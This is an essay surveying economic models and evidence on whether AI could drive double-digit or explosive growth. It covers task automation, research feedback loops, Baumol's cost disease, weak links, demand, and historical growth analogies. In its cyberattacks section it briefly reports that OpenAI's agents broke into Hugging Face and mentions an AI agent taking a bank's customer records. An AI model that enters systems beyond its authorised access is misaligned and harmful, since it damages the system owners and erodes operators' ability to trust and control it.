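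This gain happens only once, like the gain from the light bulb. A hundredfold rise means 58 percent growth a year if it takes ten years, and a little under 10 percent if it takes fifty. If AI took over half of all tasks in ten years, output would grow by about 15 percent a year over that decade, then return to its old rate of growth.

Aghion and colleagues use the same reasoning to show how automation could produce ordinary growth. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year and the elasticity is 0.5, the economy grows by about 2 percent a year indefinitely, even as people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero. In their simulation of this case, labour still earns about two thirds of income at the end, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. On this view, steam, electricity and computers could all have been part of a long process that automated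 about 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Very cheap general cognition would break this pattern only if it automated them much faster. Growth of 30 percent a year would require automating about 12 percent of them each year.

A forecaster who expects AI to behave like earlier technologies is in effect assuming that it will automate the remaining work at about the usual speed. There is good reason to expect faster automation, because AI can do a wide range of mental tasks, while motors and computers each automated a narrower set. But slow adoption would reduce that speed, because a task that AI could do still counts as a human task if firms give it to people.

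The assumption that AI is free is also generous. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computers in the world could run at most about 100 million AI workers if each needed as much computing as a human brain, compared with an American labour force of 165 million. They also note that if AI supplied only nine times as much work on each task as people did, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with everything automated. The assumption that workers can move freely matters just as much, because at 50 percent automation half of them would have to change what they do. Korinek and colleagues also use an elasticity of 0.5, but their extreme scenario raises GDP by only 32 percent by 2030, partly because its AI makes tasks cheaper without making them free.

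No one has measured the share that AI has automated in this strict sense. AI saves about 2 percent of American working hours, mostly for people who still do the task themselves with some help. Software development is probably furthest along, so the gains should show up there first if the formula is roughly right. The next section covers which tasks would be left and how much they would cost.

### Research

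AI that speeds up research could raise growth for longer than a one-time gain would, and it is the only one of these routes whose mathematics includes a tipping point. This is most likely to start in AI research, where better AI helps researchers build the next generation of AI, which then helps them more. Chan and colleagues call the extreme version, in which years of progress take months or less, an intelligence explosion.

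Whether software progress speeds itself up depends on which of two effects is stronger. Each improvement in software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement is also harder to find. Economists summarise the balance with a number $r$, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If $r$ is 1, every doubling takes as long as the one before. If it is 0.8, each takes 19 percent longer, and progress slows. If it is 1.2, each takes 11 percent less time, and after six doublings the pace has doubled.

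Growth wouldn't jump when $r$ passed 1. The growth paths for $r = 0.95$ and $r = 1.05$ would look almost the same at first and separate only after several doublings. The tipping point would therefore be hard to recognise in advance, and quite hard even after it had passed.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, all with wide uncertainty. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, they calculate that AI would progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They also calculate that one leading company's current chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than current models.

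Those estimates are for full automation, which hasn't happened. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback is now, when AI does only part of the research. They measured AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9 percent make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times for gains of 15 percent.

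They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, which may be too high. They also find that the figure has been rising, and Anthropic's own reports are consistent with this. AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. People still choose the projects and judge the results, so AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done.

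#### Wider feedback

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from AI software to the whole economy. In their model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which output in the equations becomes infinite. No real economy can do that, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would rise until something outside the model stopped it.

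Their most surprising claim is that tasks AI can't do don't prevent this if automation moves fast enough. It follows from the same arithmetic as the share of tasks. The tasks left to people hold research back, but if AI takes them over quickly enough, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks and progress continues. The result therefore assumes fast automation outside software, which people who trust the historical record doubt.

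Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* divides AI progress into three feedback loops and gives rough odds that each could keep accelerating by itself: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for producing more chips. The software loop is the least certain but also the fastest, because a company can use better software almost at once. Better hardware usually has to wait years for factories, as Chan and colleagues point out.

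Some of the same people worked on several of these sources. Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and Basil Halperin all worked on the innovation model. Davidson, who works at Forethought, and Korinek also co-wrote Chan's paper, and Halperin worked on Cunningham's. Forethought based its odds on mathematics by two of the people who wrote the innovation model. Several of Chan's other co-authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their agreement that an explosion is possible is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from separate groups using different models would be.

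#### What could slow it down

Running millions of AI researchers wouldn't make progress millions of times faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the assumption in standard models that any number of researchers can work in parallel, with each doubling speeding up progress by the same proportion. Someone has to split the research into useful pieces and combine the results, and many ideas depend on the result of the previous experiment. The author still thinks explosive progress is probable, but argues that these constraints weaken the usual case for it.

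AI researchers also need computers to run their experiments. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. Researchers don't know whether this is necessary. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a large model, but companies already extrapolate from very small ones and might learn to do it better. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, which limits how often a new generation can appear, although developers can improve an existing model in the meantime.

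Cunningham and colleagues raise a different possibility, that AI improves quickly at a narrow set of skills and slowly at everything else. AI that becomes excellent at making training cheaper could greatly speed up progress inside AI companies and still be no better at running a hospital's billing department, and economic growth depends on the broader skills.

Physical experiments matter more for the rest of science than for AI research. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into mental and physical ones and show that output explodes along with intelligence if a superintelligent AI can keep making physical tasks more productive, but not if physical productivity has a ceiling. They add that good ideas might still run out even if AI were a far better researcher than any person, just as better fishermen don't change "what is in the pond".

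In the Anthropic scenarios, which Korinek worked on, physical tasks hold research back, whereas the model he built with Davidson and Halperin can explode within six years. The results are compatible because the scenarios stop at 2030 and leave out some of the feedback that drives the explosion. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

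Research also raises growth less than many people assume. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate implying that American productivity grows, in the long run, at about a third of the rate at which research effort grows. To raise productivity by 10 percent a year, effective research effort would have to grow by about 31 percent a year, doubling every two and a half years. With full automation, AI could easily supply that much thinking, but it could supply the experiments only in fields where computers can run them. A drug programme that spends four years on design and analysis and six years on trials would still take six years if AI did the thinking instantly, so drugs would arrive at most 1.7 times as fast unless AI also shortened the trials.

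## What would hold growth back even if most thinking were automated?

Drug trials would still take six years if AI did all the design and analysis instantly, and much of the economy may work the same way. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. Unlike many sceptics, they expect AI's abilities to explode and think this has already begun. They also accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out an economy that doubles every year. They still consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline, but they call the uncertainty enormous and say they aren't making a forecast.

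Moll and Imas advise people to ask first how much richer a country will be in 15 years, and then to convert the answer into a growth rate. Doubling income in that time takes average growth of 4.7 percent a year, but growth can't jump from 2 percent overnight. If it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 6 percent for the next ten. Growth of 16.6 percent a year, slightly above Amodei's range, would make people a hundred times richer in 30 years.

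Moll and Imas list five conditions for double-digit growth. First, AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. Second, people have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes. Third, someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the value created. Fifth, AI has to automate research, so that technology advances explosively.

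They say all five conditions must hold, which is too strict for a short burst of growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent in the year to 2030, although faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity. Double-digit growth can therefore last a few years without a research boom, but probably not decades.

Moll has also bet on his view. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person is 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

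At these odds, the bet is fair to both sides if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill's side can therefore expect to profit while still thinking explosive growth unlikely. The bet is also a poor test of the 4 to 5 percent baseline. If the economy grew by 12 percent every year until 2033, Moll would win even though he and Imas had been badly wrong.

### How much of the economy AI can reach

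Even firms that adopt AI immediately can use it only for work it can do. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), an Oxford researcher argues that AI could raise output in manufacturing, law and banking but would do little for care, construction or hospitality. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 percent.

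That figure is too high for the change it describes, because it assumes people want twice as many contracts, bank services and factory goods. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 from the previous section, some of the workers would move to other industries instead, and total output would rise by about 13 percent. But the list of industries is too short. Hospitals have billing departments and building firms have estimators, so AI can do some of the work in almost every industry. Korinek and colleagues count by occupation instead, and treat all management, professional, sales and office jobs as open to AI.

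Automating part of the work can be enough for very fast growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. In the simulation, growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The researchers were surprised that growth rose so much so early.

The speed of automation explains much of the difference between their result and Moll and Imas's baseline. By the task-share formula in the previous section, automating 30 percent of tasks at no cost roughly doubles output. This adds almost 20 percent a year to growth if it takes four years and a little under 5 percent if it takes fifteen, so forecasters who agree about which work AI will take over can still differ fourfold on growth.

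### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive even though nothing about them changes, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet now as they did in 1826. Their pay has risen anyway, because orchestras have to compete for workers against industries where productivity has grown. Live music becomes more expensive relative to shirts or radios.

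The reverse happens to goods that get cheaper. People buy more of them but often spend less on them in total. These goods then take up a smaller share of people's budgets, so further improvements in producing them matter less to buyers.

Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on services that need a person, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two.

| Price of AI-made goods, compared with human services | Share of spending on AI-made goods | Output per worker |
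|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 1 |
| A quarter | 33% | 1.8 times |
| A hundredth | 9% | 3.3 times |
| A ten-thousandth | 1% | 3.9 times |

Cutting the price of AI-made goods to a hundredth of its original level more than triples output. A second hundredfold cut is just as great a technical achievement, but it raises output by only another 19 percent. However cheap these goods become, output can't rise above four times its original level, because people end up spending nearly all their money on human services.

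The same process shows up in growth rates. Overall productivity growth is approximately

$$g \approx s\,g_{AI} + (1-s)\,g_H$$

Here $s$ is the share of spending on AI-made goods, $g_{AI}$ is productivity growth in making them, and $g_H$ is productivity growth in human services. If $g_{AI}$ is 30 percent a year and $g_H$ is 1 percent, the economy grows by 15.5 percent a year when AI-made goods make up half of spending. It grows by 3.6 percent when they make up 9 percent, and by 1.3 percent when they make up 1 percent, even though $g_{AI}$ is still 30 percent.

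Farming is the clearest historical case. *On not feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Benjamin Jones, who mentions an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine in 2018. Farming used to produce about half of GDP and now produces a couple of percent. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle gives similar examples in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). An hour of good reading light took about three hours of work to buy in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 percent.

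Coyle concludes that these technologies are fundamental to the economy but no longer drive its growth, and she expects the same of AI. Her figures support this, but they don't show that the gains were small while they lasted. In the table, AI-made goods have already more than tripled output by the time they fall to 9 percent of spending. Once a technology's share of spending is small, further improvements add little to growth, but its past contribution may still have been very large.

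A commentator in Gulf Times goes further and claims that a wonder drug, made in automated factories with almost free energy, would count for almost nothing in global GDP. The drug would be a tiny share of spending, but statisticians adjust growth for price changes, so as the drug got cheaper they would record much of the gain. They would miss more of it if the drug were almost free from the start, as they do with free digital services.

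#### When spending doesn't shrink

The share of spending that goes to AI-made goods shrinks as they get cheaper only if the elasticity is below 1. With an elasticity of exactly 1, they would keep half of all spending at any price, and cutting their price to a hundredth would raise output tenfold. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same price cut would raise their share to 91 percent and output thirtyfold. The cost disease therefore seriously limits growth only if people find it hard to replace human services with AI-made goods.

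The evidence on this elasticity is thin. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 because an earlier study of automation used it, and that study took it from an estimate covering three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above it. Past technologies have varied too. According to the Gulf Times article, telecommunications' share of GDP had hardly changed by 2017 despite thirty years of enormous improvement, which fits an elasticity near 1. Computers became a much larger part of business equipment in the 1980s even as they got cheaper, because firms kept finding new uses for them.

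AI could go through a similar stage. If people discover new uses for cheap thinking faster than its price falls, spending on AI could grow for 10 or 20 years before it shrinks. Moll and Imas's baseline covers the next 10 to 15 years, so the cost disease could easily set in too late to support that baseline.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a version of the cost disease appears early. By 2030, pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34 percent higher. Electricians and carers become expensive because AI does so much of the other work. Growth still reaches 15 percent, so the cost disease doesn't prevent a large, rapid gain.

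### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure how automation has affected growth. They divide the work in major American industries into tasks and use growth accounting to separate improvements in machines from improvements in people. They call the tasks that hold output back weak links. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, meaning that doing more of one task doesn't easily make up for doing too little of another, and they assume a value below 0.5.

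Jones and Tonetti find that most growth in total factor productivity has come from better machines. On individual tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. They conclude that automation helps mainly by moving tasks to machines, which improve quickly.

Most of the gains from automating a task can come years after a machine takes it over. If a firm switches to a machine as soon as it costs the same as a worker, the firm saves nothing at first. If the machine then improves 3 percent a year faster than the worker would have, the task costs about 26 percent less than it would with a worker after ten years, and 59 percent less after thirty. But AI may improve much faster than past machines did. If it improved 30 percent a year faster than the worker, the saving would reach 59 percent in about three and a half years.

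Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs, which people do least productively. They connect this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that hard mental work, such as long calculations, is easier for computers than things any child can do, such as picking up a toy. If they are right, the tasks left to people are those that people do well and that are hard for machines.

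They then built a model in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas, and matched it to the historical evidence. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor blog, July 2026) described the fastest path they consider, "Moore's Law Everywhere", named after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. On that path, annual growth rises to 13 percent by 2040.

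A growth rate of 13 percent in 2040 falls within Moll and Imas's 15 years, so even a model in which weak links strongly limit growth can produce double-digit rates in that time if machines improve fast enough. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

Jones and Tonetti match their model to more than 40 years of data. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that what we have learned in the last three to five years should change the model's basic settings. He also points out that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself.

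Coey is right about the limits of the method, because a model fitted to past automation is a more sophisticated kind of historical base rate and can't test whether AI will break the pattern it assumes. But Jones and Tonetti do explain why growth stayed so steady through two centuries of dramatic automation, which a simple base rate does not. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to say which part of that explanation will stop applying.

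### O-ring production

Weak links limit how much an economy can produce, and they can also limit quality. Economists call production an O-ring process when a mistake at one step ruins the work done at all the others. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. If each step's quality is a number between 0 and 1, the value of the result is proportional to

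$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

Suppose a consulting report takes five steps, each done at a quality of 0.9, and the qualities multiply. The result is worth 59 percent of a perfect report. If AI does four of the steps perfectly and a person still does the fifth at 0.9, the report is worth 90 percent. Better AI can't raise that further, because only the person's step can still be improved.

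In *O-Ring Automation*, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this idea to AI and point out that people can put the time they save on automated tasks into the ones they still do. If the consultant uses the extra hours to raise the fifth step from 0.9 to 0.98, the report is worth 98 percent of a perfect one. The human step also becomes more valuable, because mistakes there now spoil better work. Partial automation can therefore raise a worker's pay.

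O-ring production also makes firms reluctant to use slightly worse AI, however cheap it is. Suppose a report takes five steps, each done by a person at quality 0.9 for $40 in wages, and a perfect report would sell for $1,000. Replacing one person with free AI of quality 0.6 saves $40 but lowers the report's value from about $590 to $394. AI nearly as good as a person can be worth almost nothing to such a firm, but a little more improvement makes it worth buying.

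Software already shows signs of bottlenecks. According to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If coding became 2.8 times as productive and nothing else changed, a 30 percent rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36 percent of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, testing it, reviewing the code and persuading colleagues to approve it. This calculation is rough, because 180 percent is the largest effect they found, and programmers with AI may also write more code that they never intend to release.

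Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that downloads didn't rise to match the extra releases. This is harder to explain by review or testing, since the programs had already been released. Users may have had enough apps, or the new ones may have been worse. AI should be furthest along in software, so the weak response to the new programs is a reason to doubt that customers will always want the extra output.

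### Who buys the output

Imas had already considered a more dramatic failure of demand in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* He quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that full automation would shrink the economy, because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. Imas notes that every forecast in Cunningham's collection is for positive growth, and he found no discussion of such a collapse in the economics papers behind them.

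The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues shows how large the problem could be. GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total wages are then about 1 percent lower than without AI, and income from capital is about 80 percent higher. Almost all of the gain goes to people who own companies, buildings and machines. If they neither spend nor invest it, firms can't sell everything they produce. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the feedback in which disruption reduces demand and lower demand causes more disruption.

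A permanent collapse in demand still seems unlikely. Owners can invest the money they don't spend in data centres and factories, which also count as output. Central banks can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing, and governments can tax some of the gains and give them to households. The greater danger is a few years of weak demand while institutions adjust, which would be enough to make a forecast for 2030 wrong.

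#### Investment

Firms would also have to build a great deal of equipment. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario requires 56 percent more capital by 2030. If an economy's capital is worth about two years of its GDP, this means extra investment of more than a year's GDP within three and a half years. By comparison, Britain's railway boom had taken 30 percent of one year's GDP by 1855.

Current spending is much smaller. The Korea Times article puts the AI buildout at $2.4 trillion, less than a tenth of one year's American GDP, and its author expects a market crash to follow. A crash would reduce households' savings and make investors cautious for years. He also thinks data centres' demand for electricity could keep inflation and interest rates high, which would make all other investment more expensive.

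Moll and Imas's condition about investment is therefore hard to meet, at least in the short run. But Korinek and colleagues treat slow investment as temporary, because firms can always build more machines eventually.

#### Output that cancels out

Some extra output wouldn't raise GDP even if firms bought it. The Gulf Times commentator gives the example of two law firms that both use AI to search every precedent. Neither gains a lasting advantage, and their clients get the same verdict after longer arguments. Advertisers who use AI to compete for the same customers are in the same position.

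National accounting supports his point. GDP counts only final products, and a company's legal fees and advertising are costs of making them. If AI doubles the number of legal arguments and the company sells no more goods, GDP stays the same. AI could still help if the same contests took fewer people, freeing the others for other work. That depends on rivals agreeing to stop at the old level of effort, which lawyers have little reason to do.

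### Cyberattacks

Moll and Imas's condition about cyberattacks is the easiest to misunderstand, because a steady loss lowers the level of GDP but not its long-run growth rate. If AI-driven attacks began destroying 2 percent of an economy's output every year, growth would be about 2 percentage points lower in the first year and then return to normal. To reduce growth from 10 to 5 percent permanently, attackers would have to destroy about another 5 percent of output each year, on top of existing losses.

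Attacks could hold growth back more by making firms afraid of AI than by the damage they do. A bank that has lost its customer records to an AI agent will probably keep people checking the agents it uses, and other banks may do the same. Firms also have reason to fear agents that aren't run by criminals, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These fears would delay the gains from AI without removing them, but a single catastrophic attack, on a payment system for example, could cause a deep recession on its own.

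### Which limits are permanent

Delays reduce growth only while they last, but permanent limits cap how rich AI can make people, so a forecast of the next 15 years depends heavily on telling them apart. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and concluded that together they don't decisively rule it out. Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible.

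The need for human hands would probably delay growth for a long time. Robots could eventually build houses and look after hotel rooms, and their number, like that of AI workers, could grow much faster than the number of people. The forecaster Matthew Barnett relies on this difference in growth rates in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Damon Binder takes the argument further and predicts an "industrial explosion", in which AI rapidly expands physical production. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder shows that this is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

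The speed of such an expansion depends on how long factories and robots take to double in number. If doubling takes ten years, physical output can grow by about 7 percent a year. If it takes five years, output can grow by 15 percent a year, and if it takes two, by 41 percent. Today's factories also depend on mines, power stations and ships, so whichever of these expanded most slowly would limit growth. Developers would have to make capable robots before any of this could start.

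Land, minerals and energy are a more lasting limit, and Moll and Imas include scarce physical inputs among the things that could absorb people's spending. AI can help find more copper or generate more power, but it can't create more beachfront land in Malibu. As other goods get cheaper, people will probably spend more of their money competing for things in fixed supply, which raises prices without raising output.

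People could also continue to prefer that other people provide some services, which Moll and Imas call relational goods. Coyle thinks future growth will come from human relationships, and that people will value handmade things more once machines can produce almost unlimited quantities of everything else. She also asks what the extra output would be for, since growth depends on meeting needs people actually have. One answer is that most people would like to live as the rich already do, so demand for ordinary goods is far from satisfied.

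A preference for human service is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems, because people tend to find substitutes when something gets expensive. Coey (2025) quotes Baumol as saying that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance and raised productivity in them spectacularly. A quartet can now reach millions of listeners with one recording. Many people still pay for concerts, but they hear most of their music from machines. Tutoring and some medical advice could shift to machines in the same way, since the cost disease would keep making the human version more expensive, though child care and funerals probably wouldn't.

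Human services also differ in how much other work depends on them. If an operation needs a human nurse, a shortage of nurses limits the number of operations, however good the surgical robots are. A preference for human waiters makes restaurants with waiters expensive but doesn't slow other work. Both services lower measured growth when people spend a lot on them, but hospitals have a strong incentive to find a way around a nurse shortage because it holds up the rest of the operation.

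Permanent limits alone can't justify Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth over 15 years. Suppose that for a fifth of what people now buy, they will always want human services or scarce land. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI could still make the economy 25 times as large. If that took 30 years, growth would average more than 11 percent a year. With fixed proportions, which are closer to what Jones and Tonetti assume, the economy could grow only fivefold, or 5.5 percent a year over the same period. But if it reached that lower ceiling in 15 years, growth would again be above 11 percent. The baseline therefore depends mostly on Moll and Imas being right that it will take decades to adopt AI, build robots and raise investment, even if AI does most of the thinking.

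## Do other historical comparisons fit better, and how should they be combined?

Electricity and computers are the usual precedents for AI, but the effects of AI that did people's work might be more like those of the start of farming, poor countries catching up with rich ones, or a large increase in the number of workers. AI might also resemble the microscope, which made scientists better at discovering things. These comparisons imply anything from no visible change in growth to an economy that doubles every two weeks, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one.

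### Farming and industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) found that three periods of steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit two million years of world output well. The table shows the doubling times from his May 2000 revision and the annual growth they imply.

| Period | Time for world output to double | Growth a year |
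|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 12% |

In each period, the world economy grew more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. If the next change is about as large, world output will double roughly every two weeks. Hanson thought such a change could come within a century. The comparison suits very cheap general cognition because farming and industry changed how the whole economy grew, whereas most inventions improve one part of it. Hanson cited predictions that computers would replace most human labour once a desktop computer matched the brain's computing power, in about the mid-2020s.

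His estimate rests on only two changes of period and depends heavily on how he joined the periods together. In his preferred version, industry takes over gradually from farming. When he simply added the periods up, the next doubling time ranged from under three weeks to four years, and doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year. The simpler version also did better on a test using data only up to 1900. It predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the next hundred years, while the preferred version predicted 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold.

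The preferred version has also fitted events badly since 2000. Hanson explained that growth was still below 12 percent because the change to industry was incomplete, which implies that growth should have sped up. But world output took 19 years to double after 2000, according to Roodman's *On the probability of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

Roodman dropped the separate periods and fitted a single curve to world output since 10,000 BCE. Without the random shocks and depreciation in his model, the growth rate is

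$$g = s\,Y^{B}$$

where $Y$ is world output and $s$ and $B$ are constants that he estimated from the data. If $B$ were zero, growth would be steady. He estimated 0.55, so each time the world economy doubles, its growth rate rises by 46 percent and the next doubling takes about a third less time. If one doubling took 10 years, the next would take 6.8 years, the one after that 4.7, and all the later ones together would fit within 32 years of the start. Output in the equation therefore becomes infinite on a particular date, and Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047.

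He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. In his view, output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it could collapse. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources and output falls to zero.

The curve fits recent decades poorly. To stay on it, world output would have to grow about 8 percent a year, doubling between 2019 and about 2028. Roodman finds that actual growth has fallen increasingly behind the model since 1960. When he used a different set of ancient figures and stopped the data in 2000, the median date was 2022. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made a similar projection, in which world population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1 percent a year.

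Hanson and Roodman also depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Roodman assumes that people in 10,000 BCE had an income of $400 a year, and he takes most later figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* quotes another economic historian, Gregory Clark, calling Maddison's estimates for the years before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages."

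Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced one well-known set of population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a one-time speed-up around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as thousands of years of acceleration. Roodman tested his own result by cutting the earliest figures by almost two thirds and then by nearly tripling them, which moved the median date only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. But he changed all the ancient figures in the same direction each time, so the test can't show what would happen if some were too high and others too low.

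Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data get better, and that describing those centuries as a few periods of steady growth fits the data badly. The doubts about ancient data therefore weaken the case for any particular date more than the basic claim that growth rates can change. Even Garfinkel's reading includes one large, lasting increase in the growth rate.

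### 150 years or 10,000

Davidson shows that growth forecasts depend heavily on how much history they use. A forecaster who uses the last 150 years will expect income per person in the leading economies to keep growing by about 2 percent a year for the rest of this century. But over the last 10,000 years, growth has accelerated. Growth in world output rose from 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE to 0.3 percent around 1400, and then to 3 percent soon after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second took about 500. If the intervals kept shrinking like this, growth of 30 percent would be only decades away.

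Davidson gives more weight to the 150-year record, which is recent and better measured, when forecasting the near future. The further ahead the forecast, the more weight he gives to the 10,000-year record. A forecast for 2030 and one for 2080 should therefore use different weights.

Davidson also has an explanation of why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. After about 1880, families in the leading economies had fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a steady rate. If AI systems could replace workers and researchers, extra output could pay for more AI systems, and the old cycle would start again.

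On this account, the 150-year record covers a period when economies couldn't turn extra output into extra minds, so it is the right guide as long as that remains true. Some evidence for the old cycle doesn't depend on ancient GDP. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But Davidson notes that Eurasia also had better plants and animals for farming, which could explain part of the match.

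The same theory makes the 2 percent trend a less secure starting point. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth explains the last century's steady growth. If so, income growth should slow as population growth does, unless something like AI prevents it.

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, also expects percentage growth to slow, for a different reason. He finds that TFP rises by about the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If TFP starts at 100 and rises by 1 a year, growth is 1 percent at first but 0.67 percent after fifty years. He estimates that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, but not when computers spread. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts fit the same pattern. These findings are another reason not to simply add AI's contribution to a 2 percent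 trend.

### More workers

Economies have gained workers quickly before, through immigration and through women's entry into paid work. This history is relevant if AI does whole jobs.

Suppose the share of women in paid work rises from a third to 60 percent over fifty years, roughly as it did in the United States between 1950 and 2000, while 80 percent of men work throughout. The workforce grows by 24 percent, or about 0.4 percent a year. If labour earns 60 percent of income, this adds about 0.25 percentage points to annual economic growth at first, and 0.4 points once firms have bought enough equipment for the new workers.

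Population growth has added far more workers than that without making people noticeably richer. According to Roodman, American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing by about 1.7 percent a year on average.

AI workers would add to output without adding to the number of people who share it. If they increased the workforce by 2 percent a year, output per person would grow about 2 percentage points faster each year once equipment caught up. The same increase through immigration would leave output per person roughly unchanged.

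We can therefore use the history of labour supply to estimate how much growth a given number of AI workers would produce, but not to predict how many there will be, because their number wouldn't depend on births or migration. The estimate is probably too high for AI workers who can do only office jobs, since immigrants can also do physical work.

### Catch-up growth

Japan, South Korea and China each grew by close to 10 percent a year for long periods in the second half of the twentieth century. Their factories, cities and working lives changed fast enough to support that growth, which weakens the argument that a real economy can't handle double-digit growth. Such growth does require very high investment. If an economy's capital is worth two years of its GDP and 5 percent of it wears out each year, keeping capital in step with 10 percent growth takes 30 percent of income, compared with 14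 percent for 2 percent growth.

The main flaw in this comparison is that these countries grew mostly by copying richer ones, and such growth ends when the gap closes. A country with a tenth of the leader's income that grows by 10 percent a year, while the leader grows by 2 percent, catches up in about 30 years. Japan's growth slowed as it approached the leading economies.

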